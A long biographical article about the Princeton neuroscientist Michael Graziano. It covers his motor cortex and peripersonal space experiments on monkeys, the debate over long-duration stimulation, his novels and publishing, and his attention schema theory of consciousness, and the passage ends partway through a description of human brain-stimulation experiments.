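# Michael Graziano: from motor cortex research to a theory of consciousness at Princeton

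## Education, posts at Princeton, and books

Michael Graziano (born 1967) is an American neuroscientist and novelist, and a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Princeton University. He first studied how the monkey brain tracks the space near the body, then how it controls movement. Since about 2008 he has worked on consciousness, and people outside neuroscience cite him mainly for his attention schema theory. Graziano argues that people believe they have subjective awareness because the brain keeps a simplified description of its own attention, which they draw on whenever they describe their experience.

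The theory as outlined here does not require a brain made of living cells, so it also appears in the literature on artificial intelligence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) includes it in a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, because a system with an attention mechanism and a descriptive model of that mechanism might count as conscious if Graziano is right. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) uses it as a worked example of how to move from experimental findings to a claim about what consciousness is. It is still a minority view. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, 40 respondents (16 percent) chose the attention schema as one of the most promising theories; they could choose several. The most popular choice, at 39 percent, was global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes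 it widely available to its other processes.

### The basic ideas

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses. Experimenters can record those pulses through a fine wire, or pass current through the wire to make nearby neurons fire. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and neurons in different parts of it respond to different things.

Attention here means the process by which the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others. In *For both consciousness and AI, attention is all you need*, Graziano explains that the brain needs attention because processing takes so much energy. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, so it processes a few items deeply and neglects the rest. Attention often goes where the eyes point, but a person can also stare straight ahead and concentrate on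 something off to one side, which psychologists call covert attention.

An internal model, or schema, is a simplified description that the brain keeps of something in order to predict or control it. The standard example is the body schema, which models the body's shape and position. Someone reaching for a light switch in a dark room needs a rough estimate of where the arm is and how far it extends, not an inventory of its muscles and tendons. The principle that a complex and changing process is easier to control with a model of it comes from control theory. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* traces it to work by Conant and Ashby in 1970.

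Graziano applies the same reasoning to attention. Attention is complex and changes from moment to moment, and the brain has to control it, so the brain would benefit from a simplified model of it, called an attention schema. One could accept this argument and still doubt that such a model explains awareness.

### Training and posts

Graziano received his BA from Princeton in 1989, but accounts differ on his major. Bernstein (2016), in *In Our Heads*, a profile for the Princeton alumni magazine, reports that he majored in physics, while some online biographies list psychology. Graziano (2021) does not name a subject in his *Curriculum Vitae*. Physics seems more likely because Bernstein interviewed Graziano, who sat on the magazine's advisory board at the time and could have corrected a mistake, but only a university record would settle the question. Graziano told Bernstein that he found it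 easier to do cutting-edge work in neuroscience than in physics because so much about the brain was still unknown.

From 1989 to 1991 he was a graduate student in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at MIT, where he worked with Richard Andersen on neurons that respond to visual motion. Their joint papers include a 1994 study of how neurons in MST, a motion-processing region of the monkey's visual cortex, respond to spiral patterns. While at MIT, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Psychology professor Graziano passionate about music, ventriloquism, writing novels* (2018), he went back to Princeton every weekend to continue his research there, getting up at 3 a.m. for the train, and he eventually left MIT to study at Princeton full time.

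Graziano dates the move to 1991. Neurotree's *Michael Graziano*, an entry in an online database of who trained whom, lists his change of advisers, from Andersen to the Princeton neuroscientist Charles Gross, under 1992. His own dates are probably more reliable. He completed his PhD in 1996. He lists the degree as neuroscience, but he was a student in the psychology department, which may be why the alumni magazine has called it a doctorate in psychology.

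He has stayed at Princeton ever since. By his own account, Graziano was a postdoctoral fellow from 1996 to 1998 and research staff from 1998 to 2001, then became an assistant professor in 2001, an associate professor in 2007 and a full professor in 2017. PRISM's page for a 2026 interview about conscious AI, *Michael Graziano*, gives his title as Professor of Psychology and Neuroscience. His laboratory's Princeton website lists two affiliations, the Department of Psychology and the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, in a 2026 footer on its entry for Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*.

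At Princeton he has deliberately changed fields about once a decade. "The purpose of science isn't to be an expert," he told Bernstein, who dates his decision to work on consciousness to 2008. The Daily Princetonian dates the research to 2010. Both dates can be right, since he was still publishing experimental papers on motor cortex (the part of the cortex most directly involved in controlling movement) in 2008 and 2009, and his publication list shows his first journal articles on consciousness in 2011. He wrote the 2011 articles with his wife, Sabine Kastner, a Princeton neuroscientist.

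### Charles Gross's laboratory

Graziano learned to do research in Gross's laboratory, and Gross co-authored most of his papers from the 1990s. Princeton University's *Charles Gordon Gross, father of cognitive neuroscience, dies at 83* (2019) credits Gross with finding neurons that respond best, or only, to the sight of faces, and a smaller number that respond to hands. He found the hand cells by accident. After a long series of light stimuli had failed to excite a neuron in a monkey's visual system, he waved a hand in front of the animal, and the neuron responded vigorously.

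Graziano (2020), in *An extraordinary neuroscience lab*, describes joining Gross's laboratory as an undergraduate in 1987, after taking his course on brain and behaviour. The laboratory dated from 1970 and occupied a locked wing of Green Hall, the psychology building. Graziano's first office was a desk at the back of the lunchroom. He later did some of his experiments on the space near the body, and almost all of his electrical stimulation experiments, in a room behind the lunchroom. About two hundred people passed through the laboratory before the university gutted the wing in 2003.

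Graziano chiefly remembers Gross's way of working. Gross had no research programme for students to continue, and he was openly contemptuous of scientists who kept producing papers with a single experimental procedure. The discovery of the hand cells had shown that a narrow set of stimuli could miss what a neuron responds to, so the laboratory kept drawers full of odd objects to show a monkey in case some neuron responded. They held plastic lizards, a rubber hand, a wig, scrambled photographs of faces, and brightly coloured toilet brushes, which worked well.

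Gross also pursued or championed several research directions that were "often out of the mainstream or controversial", according to *Charles Gordon Gross*, his obituary in *Neuron* (Miller and Desimone, 2019). Two of them involved Graziano. One was stimulating motor cortex to produce whole, coordinated movements, which became the centre of Graziano's work in the 2000s. The other was neurogenesis, the birth of new neurons, in adult primates. Graziano co-authored a 1999 paper in *Science* with Gross and two colleagues on neurogenesis in the adult primate cortex.

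Nearly everything in print about Gross's laboratory comes from people who loved it. Princeton University quotes Kastner as saying of Gross that no other neuroscientist of the century "produced so many future leaders", and Graziano is among her examples. Her list is still impressive, with Earl Miller and Robert Desimone at MIT, Tirin Moore at Stanford and Thomas Albright at the Salk Institute. Graziano suspects that Gross's personality explains this record, and he writes that he was never able to reproduce it in his own laboratory.

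He expanded on the subject in a short memoir, *Charlie's Lab*, which the small publisher Press 53 released in September 2023, according to the bookseller Adlibris. The publisher's page describes him as a member of the laboratory for twenty years, but only sixteen years passed between his arrival in 1987 and the demolition in 2003, and he was enrolled at MIT for two of them. The page also carries warm praise from the novelist Joyce Carol Oates and from Miller. Neither is an independent reviewer, since Oates is Gross's widow and once taught Graziano writing, and Miller was Gross's student.

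### Books on the brain

Graziano has written five books on neuroscience, four of them for general readers. The other, *The Intelligent Movement Machine* (2008), covers how the primate brain controls movement and how that control relates to the animal's natural behaviour. *The science of fiction*, a Princeton Alumni Weekly article from about 2009, calls the book the scholarly culmination of eight years of research.

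*God, Soul, Mind, Brain* (2010) was Graziano's first attempt at a theory of consciousness. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *God Soul Mind Brain*, the book is about how people's sense of their own consciousness, of other minds, and of spirits and gods may all depend on brain machinery that evolved for social life. Bernstein reports that other neuroscientists then pressed him to submit the ideas to a peer-reviewed journal, which led to the 2011 articles with Kastner. *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013) explains the attention schema theory at length for both academic and lay readers.

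In *The Spaces Between Us*, Graziano (2018) returns to his earlier research. He argues that each person has a bubble of personal space that grows or shrinks with emotional state and influences facial expressions and how people handle everyday objects. *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019) restates the attention schema theory for a wide audience and adds long arguments about conscious machines and copying minds into computers.

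Graziano's curriculum vitae wrongly lists *Rethinking Consciousness* as a finalist for the "PEN/Falkner Award, 2020". The PEN/Faulkner Award is for fiction, and this is a science book. PEN America put it on the ten-book longlist for a different prize, the PEN/E.O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award, but it was not among the five finalists. W. W. Norton's page for the book correctly describes it as "Longlisted". The Faulkner-Wisdom competition, which is unrelated to PEN, may have added to the confusion. An author's note on the bookseller Hugendubel's page for *The Love Song of Monkey* lists Graziano as a 2007 finalist in that competition's novella category.

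W. W. Norton also prints extracts from reviews. Aaron Schurger, in *Science*, calls the theory a milestone that offers "a plausible, mechanistic answer to the hard problem" of consciousness, which is why physical processes should come with experience at all. Schurger had co-written a 2016 brain-imaging paper about awareness and attention with Graziano, so his opinion is informed but hardly detached. In the extract from *Prospect*, the reviewer describes the writing as accessible and light on jargon but does not address whether the theory is true.

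He has probably reached more people through journalism. His curriculum vitae lists 36 articles and video essays for the general public between 2010 and 2020, ten of them in *The Atlantic*, including eight in 2016. Their tone is generally blunt, as in the title "Most popular theories of consciousness are worse than wrong".

### Fiction and Leapfrog Press

Graziano took writing courses with Oates as an undergraduate. His novella *Hiding Places* appeared in the *New England Review* in 1997, a year after his doctorate. His book *The Seclusion Zone* reached the Faulkner-Wisdom final.

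Around 2007 he and his sister Lisa Graziano bought Leapfrog Press, a small literary publisher in Massachusetts. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Lisa ran the business, and Michael helped edit books and choose new writers. They planned to publish five titles a year and wanted books that larger publishers might not take on. Leapfrog then published his novels, his children's books and *God, Soul, Mind, Brain*, the first book-length version of his ideas about consciousness. Many writers have published through their own companies, but publication by Leapfrog alone is not evidence that an outside editor approved his books.

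*The Love Song of Monkey* (2008) is a comic novel about Jonathan, a man with AIDS, whose experimental treatment goes wrong. His wife and his doctor think he is dead and drop him into the Atlantic. He lies on the sea floor, able to think but not to move, and considers his wife's infidelity and his love for her until he surfaces with superhuman powers. Graziano, who studied how the brain produces movement, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that psychology shows in his characters, who are mixtures of good and bad. He said the novel is about accepting that people "can be loving and cruel, generous and destructive", and forgiving the contradiction.

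*Cretaceous Dawn* (2008), which he wrote with Lisa, is an adventure set in the age of the dinosaurs. He leaves it off his curriculum vitae, which is why he lists three novels and Bernstein counts four. *The Divine Farce* followed in 2009. *Death My Own Way* (2012) appears to be the novel Bernstein mentions about the last hours of a dying man.

Most independent reviews of Graziano's fiction date from the autumn of 2009, including those in *Publishers Weekly*, the book site Geekscribe and the *Barnstable Patriot*, a newspaper on Cape Cod, where Leapfrog had its office. Reviewers praised the fiction's originality and surreal imagination. Graziano described it to *The Daily Princetonian* as "deliciously absurd".

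Graziano publishes his children's books under the name B. B. Wurge so that children don't pick up his adult novels by mistake. Wurge's fictional biography describes him as a super-intelligent orangutan who lives in a New York elevator. In *Billy and the Birdfrogs* (2008), a nine-year-old hunts for the creatures invading his house. *Squiggle* came out in 2009. In *The Last Notebook of Leonardo* (2010), a scientist turns himself into an orangutan and takes his son to the moon to look for Leonardo da Vinci's resting place. That book won a Moonbeam award for children's books, which Graziano dates to 2010 and The Daily Princetonian dates to 2011.

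Graziano also composes music and has six symphonies and five works for string quartet in print. He told Bernstein that he chose neuroscience partly because a neuroscientist can write symphonies in his spare time, but a composer can't do neuroscience in a garage.

Graziano took an orangutan hand puppet named Kevin on his children's book tours as Wurge's nephew. The Daily Princetonian reports that working with Kevin sparked his interest in consciousness, but Bernstein writes that the question had already interested him for a long time. After the book tours, Graziano brought Kevin into his lectures, where he uses a few minutes of ventriloquism to show how readily people credit a mind to something they know is a puppet.

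## Experiments on monkeys: space near the body and the control of movement

Graziano studied the monkey brain with three methods. Recording from a single neuron shows what makes it fire, but not how the rest of the brain uses the signal. Injecting a drug that silences or excites a small patch of cortex shows whether that patch affects behaviour. Stimulating a patch electrically shows what movement it can produce, which may differ from what it does normally. In the 1990s, working with Gross, Graziano mostly recorded from neurons. He added stimulation and drugs in the 2000s.

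### Neurons that respond to nearby objects

Many of the recordings came from ventral premotor cortex, a region just in front of primary motor cortex. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues had already described neurons there that respond both to touch on part of the body and to the sight of an object near that part. Few respond to anything more than about 30 cm away. Researchers call this nearby space peripersonal space. The neurons also respond only to real objects. Graziano and Gross got no response when they projected bars, spots and moving patterns onto a screen only 10 cm from a monkey's eyes, so they used objects such as a ping-pong ball on the end of a rod.

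Each neuron has a visual receptive field, the region in which an object makes it respond. In most visual areas of the brain, these fields move with the eyes. Rizzolatti's group had found that in ventral premotor cortex they usually stay in place when the eyes move, but this did not show whether they were fixed to the head, the chest, the arm or even the monkey's chair.

Graziano and Gross moved the eyes, head and arm separately to see which of them the neurons' visual fields followed. *Coding of visual space by premotor neurons* (1994), their first report, showed that the visual fields near the arm moved with the arm and not with the eyes. *Visuospatial Properties of Ventral Premotor Cortex* (Graziano, Hu and Gross, 1997) gave the full results. The visual field followed the arm in 70 percent of the neurons that responded to a touch on the arm, and followed the eyes or head in none of them.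 It followed the head in 95 percent of the neurons that responded to a touch on the face. The effect of arm position was similar in a monkey under anaesthesia, so it does not depend on the animal paying attention or planning to move. The brain has to combine visual input with the positions of the eyes, head and arm to produce such a signal, so it needs something like a body schema.

In a 1997 paper in *Science*, the same three researchers tested whether the neurons keep firing when the monkey can no longer see the object. One neuron they recorded responded to a touch on the left eyebrow and to objects near the face. Each trial began in darkness, with a plastic rod already near the monkey's face, and the neuron fired at its low baseline rate. The lights came on, the monkey saw the rod, and about 200 milliseconds later the neuron began to fire faster. The lights went off again after one second,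 but five seconds into the darkness the neuron was still firing at more than twice its baseline rate.

The experimenters then lit the rod a second time, switched off the lights and silently swung the rod away. The neuron kept firing as though the rod were still there. Its rate fell to baseline only when the lights returned and the monkey could see that the rod had gone. A dim view of the rod can't explain this firing, because the rod was absent for most of the second dark period.

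Of the 42 neurons in this test, 15 behaved in this way and 22 responded only while the rod was visible. The group also turned a monkey's head in the dark. A neuron whose visual field moved with the head began to fire when the turn brought its field over the place where the monkey had last seen the rod. Only two of the 15 neurons had fields small enough for this version of the test, and both showed the effect.

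In 1999 Graziano, Lina Reiss and Gross extended this work to sound in a paper in *Nature*. Of the neurons that responded to a touch on the back of the head, 53 percent also responded to both nearby sights and nearby sounds. Closer sounds are usually louder, so the group played bursts of noise from 10, 30 and 50 cm away and varied the volume separately. Of 44 neurons, 26 responded better to closer sounds regardless of their loudness at the monkey's head, and another 15 were sensitive to loudness alone.

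By then Graziano and Gross could predict well what would make one of these neurons fire, but did not know what the neurons were for. The 1994 paper suggested that they help guide reaching. The longer 1997 paper added head movements, "such as for flinching, biting, or, in the case of humans, kissing". Recording alone could not show which of these actions the neurons served, since all of them would require information about where nearby objects are.

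### Defensive movements

In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) passed current for half a second through sites where they had found neurons that responded to both touch and visual stimuli. At all 50 such sites, in two monkeys, the resulting posture was consistent with avoiding or fending off an object in the space where the neurons responded to objects. At one site, the neurons responded to a touch on the left temple and to objects near it. Stimulating this site closed the left eye, pulled the face into a grimace, turned the head to the right and thrust the left arm up and outward with the palm facing away.

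Graziano and colleagues thought it unlikely that the monkeys were flinching from an unpleasant sensation, because the movements began within 33 milliseconds, probably too fast for a reaction to one. The monkeys also went back to resting or eating fruit as soon as the current stopped, whereas real threats left them agitated. The movements persisted even under anaesthesia, although they became weaker and less consistent.

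A second concern was that electrical current excites nerve fibres passing through a site as well as the neurons that live there, so the flinches could have started somewhere else. In *Super-Flinchers and Nerves of Steel*, Dylan Cooke and Graziano (2004) used two drugs that avoid this problem. Bicuculline makes neurons more active by blocking the inhibition that normally restrains them, while muscimol imitates that inhibition and silences them. They made ten injections of each drug in two monkeys and measured how the animals reacted to a puff of air on the cheek.

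The normal reaction has two phases. The first is a fast startle, similar on both sides of the body, which researchers attribute to structures below the cortex. In the second, longer phase, the animal protects the threatened spot, for instance by squinting more on that side or raising an arm. If the neurons help to direct defence, the drugs should change the second phase but not the startle.

Bicuculline strengthened the monkey's reaction to the puff. At one site, the hand moved an average of 38 mm before the injection and 142 mm after it. Activity in the muscle around the eye hardly changed during the startle but rose by 157 percent in the second phase. Even a slowly approaching cotton swab, which the monkey had mostly ignored before, could now set off a flinch. Bicuculline also made the neurons fire in spontaneous bursts, and a flinch followed each burst although nothing had threatened the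 animal. Muscimol weakened the reaction, reducing the average lift of the upper lip at one site from 2.5 to 1.5 mm.

Cooke and Graziano also injected both drugs at sites within 2 mm of the zone and found no significant effect on either phase. Bicuculline in the zone did not change ordinary blinks or brow movements, which use the same eye muscle, so the drug had not simply made the face twitchy.

The muscimol result is probably the best evidence in this line of work about what the neurons normally do. Bicuculline and electric current impose activity on the brain, whereas muscimol removes it and weakens a natural reaction to a real stimulus. The reaction did not disappear, so other regions presumably contribute. Cooke and Graziano also allowed that the zone may have other functions they had not tested. Ten injections per drug is a small number, but the zone is only 2 to 3 mm across and each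 injection risks damaging it.

### Half-second stimulation

The defensive sites were a small part of the 2002 experiment, which covered 341 sites in and around motor cortex. Most earlier researchers had stimulated this region for less than 50 milliseconds at a time. They wanted to know which part of the body each site affected, and a brief muscle twitch was enough to show that. Graziano, Charlotte Taylor and Tirin Moore chose 500 milliseconds because a monkey's reach and the neuronal activity that accompanies it last about that long. Scientists who studied eye movements already matched the length of their stimulation to the length of the movement. In motor cortex, David Ferrier had used long stimulation in 1873 and seen movements that looked purposeful.

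At one site the current made the monkey's left hand close into a grip, turn towards the face and move to the mouth, while the mouth opened. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand started. If the monkey was reaching for a piece of fruit, it broke off the reach, brought its empty hand to its mouth, and reached again when the current stopped. If an obstacle was in the way, the hand hit it and stayed pressed against it. The movement looked natural, but the monkey was not adjusting it to reach a goal. When the current lasted only 100 milliseconds, the same movement began but stopped short.

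Stimulation brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture at 279 of the 324 sites in motor and premotor cortex (86 percent). Another 17 sites lay outside these areas. Neighbouring sites tended to send the hand to nearby positions, so the cortex held a rough map of hand positions around the body. The sites that sent the hand to the mouth were clustered together in each monkey.

Graziano and colleagues also tested whether a site controls a fixed set of muscles. At one site, stimulation brought the elbow to a half-bent position. When they held the arm straight and stimulated the site briefly, the biceps, which bends the elbow, became active. When they held the arm fully bent, the triceps, which straightens it, became active instead. The same current at the same site therefore activated different muscles, depending on which way the arm had to move. Much of the later argument depends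 on this observation.

### The homunculus and the action map

Textbooks usually present motor cortex as a map of the body. In the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' brains during surgery and noted which part of the body moved. The familiar drawing of his results, the homunculus or "little man", shows a distorted figure stretched over the cortex with its feet at the top of the brain and its face near the bottom.

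The map's broad order is real, and the 2002 experiment reproduced it with both short and long stimulation. But the details have never fitted the map well. Within the arm region, sites for the fingers, wrist, elbow and shoulder are mixed together, and the same muscle is represented in several places. Penfield's own data already showed that the areas for different body parts overlap.

Graziano proposes that the cortex also has an action map, with different zones emphasising different kinds of useful behaviour. Discover's *A Paradigm Shift for the Motor Cortex?* lists reaching to grasp, defence, and climbing or leaping among his categories. A zone for eating would have to mix body parts that a pure body map would keep separate, because eating needs the hand, arm and mouth together. The apparent disorder in the muscle map might therefore reflect how the cortex organises actions.

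Graziano and his student Tyson Aflalo tried to derive the layout of the motor cortex from this idea. Movements vary in many ways, including which body parts they use, where the hand ends up and what the action is for. The cortex is a sheet with only two dimensions in which to arrange them, so some similar movements have to be separated or repeated in more than one place.

*Possible origins of the complex topographic organization of motor cortex* (2006) describes an early version of the model, which used a Kohonen network, an algorithm that arranges items on a grid so that similar items end up close together. Three requirements competed for space on the grid: a map of the body, a map of hand locations, and a division into types of action. None of them alone could explain the layout of the real cortex. In *Mapping Behavioral Repertoire onto the Cortex* (2007), Graziano and Aflalo extended the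 argument to several neighbouring areas, including two that control eye movements. They proposed that all of these areas together are a best fit of the animal's movement repertoire onto the cortical sheet. The artificial map looked much like the monkey's.

The model shows that a movement repertoire could produce the observed pattern, with its overlaps and repeated body parts. It is weaker evidence that the brain actually uses those types of action, because the modellers included them among the inputs.

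In *A New View of the Motor Cortex*, Graziano describes his action map and two older accounts as "not necessarily incompatible". One of the older accounts is the homunculus. In the other, large groups of neurons jointly specify something like the direction of the hand.

### Objections to long stimulation

The controversy began with the method. In a 2002 commentary, the neuroscientist Peter Strick pointed out that few people had stimulated motor cortex for so long. Graziano's group also used strong currents, applying 100 microamps at the hand-to-mouth site when on average less than 25 was enough to produce a visible movement. Current at that level can excite neurons over a wider area, and those neurons excite others. Graziano and his colleagues saw this spread as part of how stimulation works, because it recruits the circuit a site belongs to. They still warned that stimulation is unnatural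 and might bring out only the strongest of several movements that a site can influence.

In 2011 Darcy Griffin, Paul Cheney and colleagues made a more specific objection. They stimulated motor cortex while monkeys performed a reaching task, and measured muscle activity. If the current added to the brain's own commands, the muscle activity should have reflected a mixture of the two. They concluded that the current blocked the natural commands and replaced them, which they called neural hijacking.

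Hijacking alone doesn't refute the action map, because a current that takes over a site could still reveal which movement the site's connections are set up to produce. But many sites are active at once in ordinary behaviour, so the movement a site produces when it has sole control may be a poor guide to what it normally contributes.

The most damaging objection is about the final posture. *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns* calls Graziano's discovery remarkable but offers a simpler explanation. Stimulation may just switch on a fixed set of muscles and keep them on. The limb would then move until the pull of the muscles balanced gravity. Like a weight on a spring, it would end up in roughly the same place wherever it started, even though nothing in the brain had specified that place.

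The experimenters therefore stimulated single sites with the forelimb in different starting positions. The same muscles were active each time and the limb finished in nearly the same place, but its path varied greatly. When the limb began by hanging straight down, the movement looked natural. From other positions, the paw followed curved paths and sometimes reversed direction, visibly pulled by gravity. If the brain were controlling the whole action, it would be expected to correct for this pull.

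These results are hard to reconcile with the 2002 elbow test, in which the active muscle did depend on the position of the arm. But the detailed muscle recordings in that test come from a single site, and spinal reflexes could explain the result without a posture stored in the cortex. Straightening the arm stretches the biceps and bending it stretches the triceps, so reflexes could have boosted whichever muscle was stretched. On balance, the claim that a site specifies a complete, controlled movement looks doubtful. The more modest claim that different zones favour different kinds of action is less affected by this objection, since fixed combinations of muscles could also be laid out by their usefulness.

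### Graziano's reply and later work

Graziano answered his critics in a 2016 review, *Ethological Action Maps* (ethology is the study of natural behaviour). He conceded that electrical stimulation had made the action map controversial, but argued that the best reply was the growing support from other techniques. By his account, experiments on primates, mice and rats had confirmed and extended the original findings.

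Many studies have replicated these results. Researchers have evoked coordinated forelimb movements in cats and rats, and hand-to-mouth and defensive movements in galagos, small primates only distantly related to macaques. *Extensive complex neocortical movement topography devolves to simple output following experimental stroke* maps four kinds of forelimb movement in mice: advancing, retracting, elevating and digging. After an experimental stroke, the areas for all but elevating shrank.

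Much of this work used the same long stimulation, however. It shows that the effect is reliable and not peculiar to Graziano's monkeys, but it can't resolve the dispute with critics who accept the effect and disagree about what it means. The drug experiments are stronger evidence against their objections, though only for the defensive zone. Other researchers have also used long stimulation in macaques to evoke movements from regions that mainly process touch, and from parietal cortex further back. Some of these movements resembled Graziano's categories, but many were too complex to fit any of them.

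A later study in people also challenged the homunculus. In 2023 Evan Gordon and colleagues examined motor cortex using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They found separate regions for the foot, hand and mouth, as in the homunculus, but also found regions between them that did not belong to any one body part. These were strongly connected to one another and to a network involved in planning and control, and Gordon's group proposed that they help to coordinate the whole body. The findings support Graziano's general point that motor cortex is not organised only by body part. They do not show zones for eating, defence or climbing, however, and the two proposals divide the cortex differently.

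Half-second stimulation has become a common laboratory method. *Movement representations in motor, somatosensory, and posterior parietal cortex* describes its use to map the galago brain. *Characterizing Evoked Movement Patterns and Connectivity in Sensorimotor Cortex After Sensory Loss* reports its use in squirrel monkeys, with an upper limit for safe current taken from Graziano's work. *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements* applies it to the rat hindlimb. Short stimulation shows the muscles of a limb mixed together in the cortex, while long stimulation reveals one part of the hindlimb area that moves the leg forward and another that moves it back.

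## The attention schema theory and the experiments on people

Graziano told Bernstein that he leaves a field once he feels he is no longer contributing real insight. When he turned to consciousness in 2008, the existing theories disappointed him. He thought they explained a good deal about how the brain handles information but treated consciousness as something that just happened.

*Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (Graziano and Kastner, 2011) was the first peer-reviewed version of Graziano's alternative. Bernstein's profile is dated January 2016 online but almost certainly dates from spring 2014, since it presents *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013) as new and places a 2013 essay "last August". In the profile, Graziano was therefore describing a theory he had only begun to test.

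### From an apple to a report of experience

Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, explains the theory with the example of a man called Bob looking at an apple. Bob first says that there is a red apple in front of him. Light from the apple reaches his eyes, and his visual system builds a model of the apple. That model informs the areas of the brain where he thinks about apples, which influence the areas that control speech. The visual model is automatic, so Bob can't choose to see a banana instead. It is also simplified. The apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the brain reduces to a single colour.

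Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. He could not think or say this unless his brain contained that information, so Graziano infers that there is a second model. To identify what this model represents, he looks for something that meets three conditions. It must be able to affect neurons, or the brain could not detect it. It should also roughly resemble experience as people describe it, and come and go with the experience they report.

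He argues that attention meets all three. Strengthening the signals that represent the apple is a physical process, so neurons can detect it. Bob would describe his experience as something like a vivid mental grasp of the apple, which is a fair description of attention that leaves out the neurons. People are rarely aware of things they are not paying attention to. A driver who was not conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention.

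According to the theory, Bob's brain attends to the apple and keeps a crude model of that attention, and Bob reports the model's contents as "experience".

The weak point of Graziano's argument is that it does not single out attention. He concedes that experience also resembles the global workspace and the integration of information, the bases of two rival theories. He suggests that attention, the workspace and integration are all partial descriptions of one process, the deep processing of selected information in the cortex, which would explain why each theory appeals to some people.

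The comparison with the body schema connects the theory to Graziano's earlier research, in which he recorded from neurons whose visual fields follow the arm. The body schema usually matches the arm, but people who have lost an arm often still feel one. Graziano thinks of attention as a kind of second limb, which also moves around and grasps things.

A participant in *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, a published dialogue between researchers, doubts that conscious experience needs an elaborate model of the self. A sense of self seems to appear in early infancy, probably before a child has anything like an autobiography. This is a problem for some of Graziano's broader statements about the self, but less so for the attention schema, which he describes as automatic and continuous rather than something a person has to think.

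### Arrow B and the word "illusion"

In his 2024 paper, Graziano also argues against most other theories of consciousness. They try to explain how brain activity produces a feeling, a step he calls Arrow A. He argues that they neglect Arrow B, the step by which the feeling affects neurons so that people can think and talk about it. Without Arrow B, Bob might have a magnificent experience of the apple, but it could not be the reason he says he has one.

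The obvious reply is that people say they have experiences because they do have them. Graziano answers that something can be present in the brain without the person knowing about it, because knowing about it requires a model. For example, the brain has a complex pattern of blood flow, which nobody can report by introspection. He adds that even if a feeling could imprint itself on neurons, people would know about it only through a model of it, and the brain's models are never fully accurate.

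This argument works best against the view that experience is something extra that brain activity gives off. It has less force against someone who thinks that experience is itself a physical process in the brain, because physical processes can affect neurons without any special mechanism. But that person still has to explain how information about the experience, and not just about the apple, reaches Bob's speech. Graziano argues that global workspace theory, in its simplest form, has this problem because it explains how Bob can report an apple but not how he can report experiencing one.

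Illusionism is the view that consciousness is not what it seems to be in introspection. Graziano accepts the label but prefers "caricature", because people who hear that consciousness is an illusion tend to conclude that there is nothing there. He compares the brain's model to a photograph of a house after too many rounds of photocopying. The picture is flat and smudged, but it shows a real house, which stands for attention in his theory. He thinks a more extreme version, in which the model represents nothing at all, is unlikely, because a model of something that does not exist would probably not have evolved in nearly everyone.

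Critics object that the theory explains why people claim to have experience, but not experience itself. One could account for every word Bob says and still ask why seeing an apple feels like anything. Matthew Thurber, a reader of the alumni magazine, made a related point in a letter about Bernstein's profile, arguing that people can only arrive at such a theory through the thoughts and perceptions it treats as a delusion.

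Graziano replies that asking where the experience is in his account is like asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". He thinks that explaining why people believe and say they are conscious leaves nothing more to explain. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this, because both sides expect people to say the same things. But experiments can test whether the brain has an attention schema, what the schema does, and whether the brain uses the same machinery to model other people's attention.

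### Patients who lose half of space

Graziano and Kastner started with how people understand other people's attention. Suppose Abel sees Bill looking at a coffee cup. Abel can better predict what Bill will do if he knows what Bill is attending to, but he doesn't need to know the details of Bill's neurons. Graziano and Kastner proposed that Abel's brain represents something simpler, an awareness located in Bill and directed at the cup. People would then use the same machinery to attribute awareness to themselves.

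If so, damage to that machinery should impair a person's own awareness. The main candidates for it were the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain that is active when people think about others' minds, and the neighbouring superior temporal sulcus. Damage to either, especially on the right, can cause hemispatial neglect, in which patients lose awareness of the left side of space. Bernstein describes a patient who draws a clock with all its numbers crowded onto the right half and notices nothing wrong. The same patient may flinch from a ball coming from the left without knowing why.

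Neglect is suggestive but disputed evidence. Some researchers link it mainly to damage above the temporoparietal junction, in parietal cortex that helps control attention. Graziano and Kastner thought part of the disagreement came from the tests. In one test, patients cross out short lines scattered over a page, and they miss the ones they are unaware of. In another, they mark the middle of a long line. They know the line is there, so this test measures a bias to one side more than a loss of awareness. Studies using the first test tended to find damage lower down, near the superior temporal sulcus. Graziano and Kastner therefore predicted two kinds of neglect, one from damage to the control of attention and one from damage to the brain's model of attention.

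They also had to explain why the patients lose only half of their awareness. They proposed that both hemispheres build the model, though unequally. A harder problem is that the right temporoparietal junction also responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention, so some researchers think it has a general role in attention and no special social one. Graziano and Kastner saw no conflict, because a region that models attention must track it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since activity in either kind of task would then support it. They described none of their evidence as conclusive.

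### Disrupting the temporoparietal junction

Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014), in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, looked for the overlap in healthy people. They first scanned 50 volunteers with functional MRI. On each trial the volunteers saw an object and then a cartoon face called Kevin, and rated how aware Kevin was of the object on a scale from 1 to 3. Kevin looked towards the object or away from it, and his expression either suited it, such as a smile at a cupcake, or did not, such as a smile at a burning house. The researchers reasoned that a region that combines these cues would be more active when they conflicted. On those trials, the temporoparietal junction was more active on both sides of the brain, as were several areas further forward.

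One to eight weeks later, 18 of the volunteers came back. They now had to press a key whenever they saw a faint dot, which the researchers had adjusted so each person detected it about half the time. On each trial, the researchers disrupted the left or right temporoparietal junction with a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. When they aimed at the spot that had been most active in that person's scan, the pulse impaired detection on the opposite side of space, a mild version of neglect (13 people, p = 0.03). When they aimed 2 cm further forward, they found no significant effect (14 people, p = 0.75).

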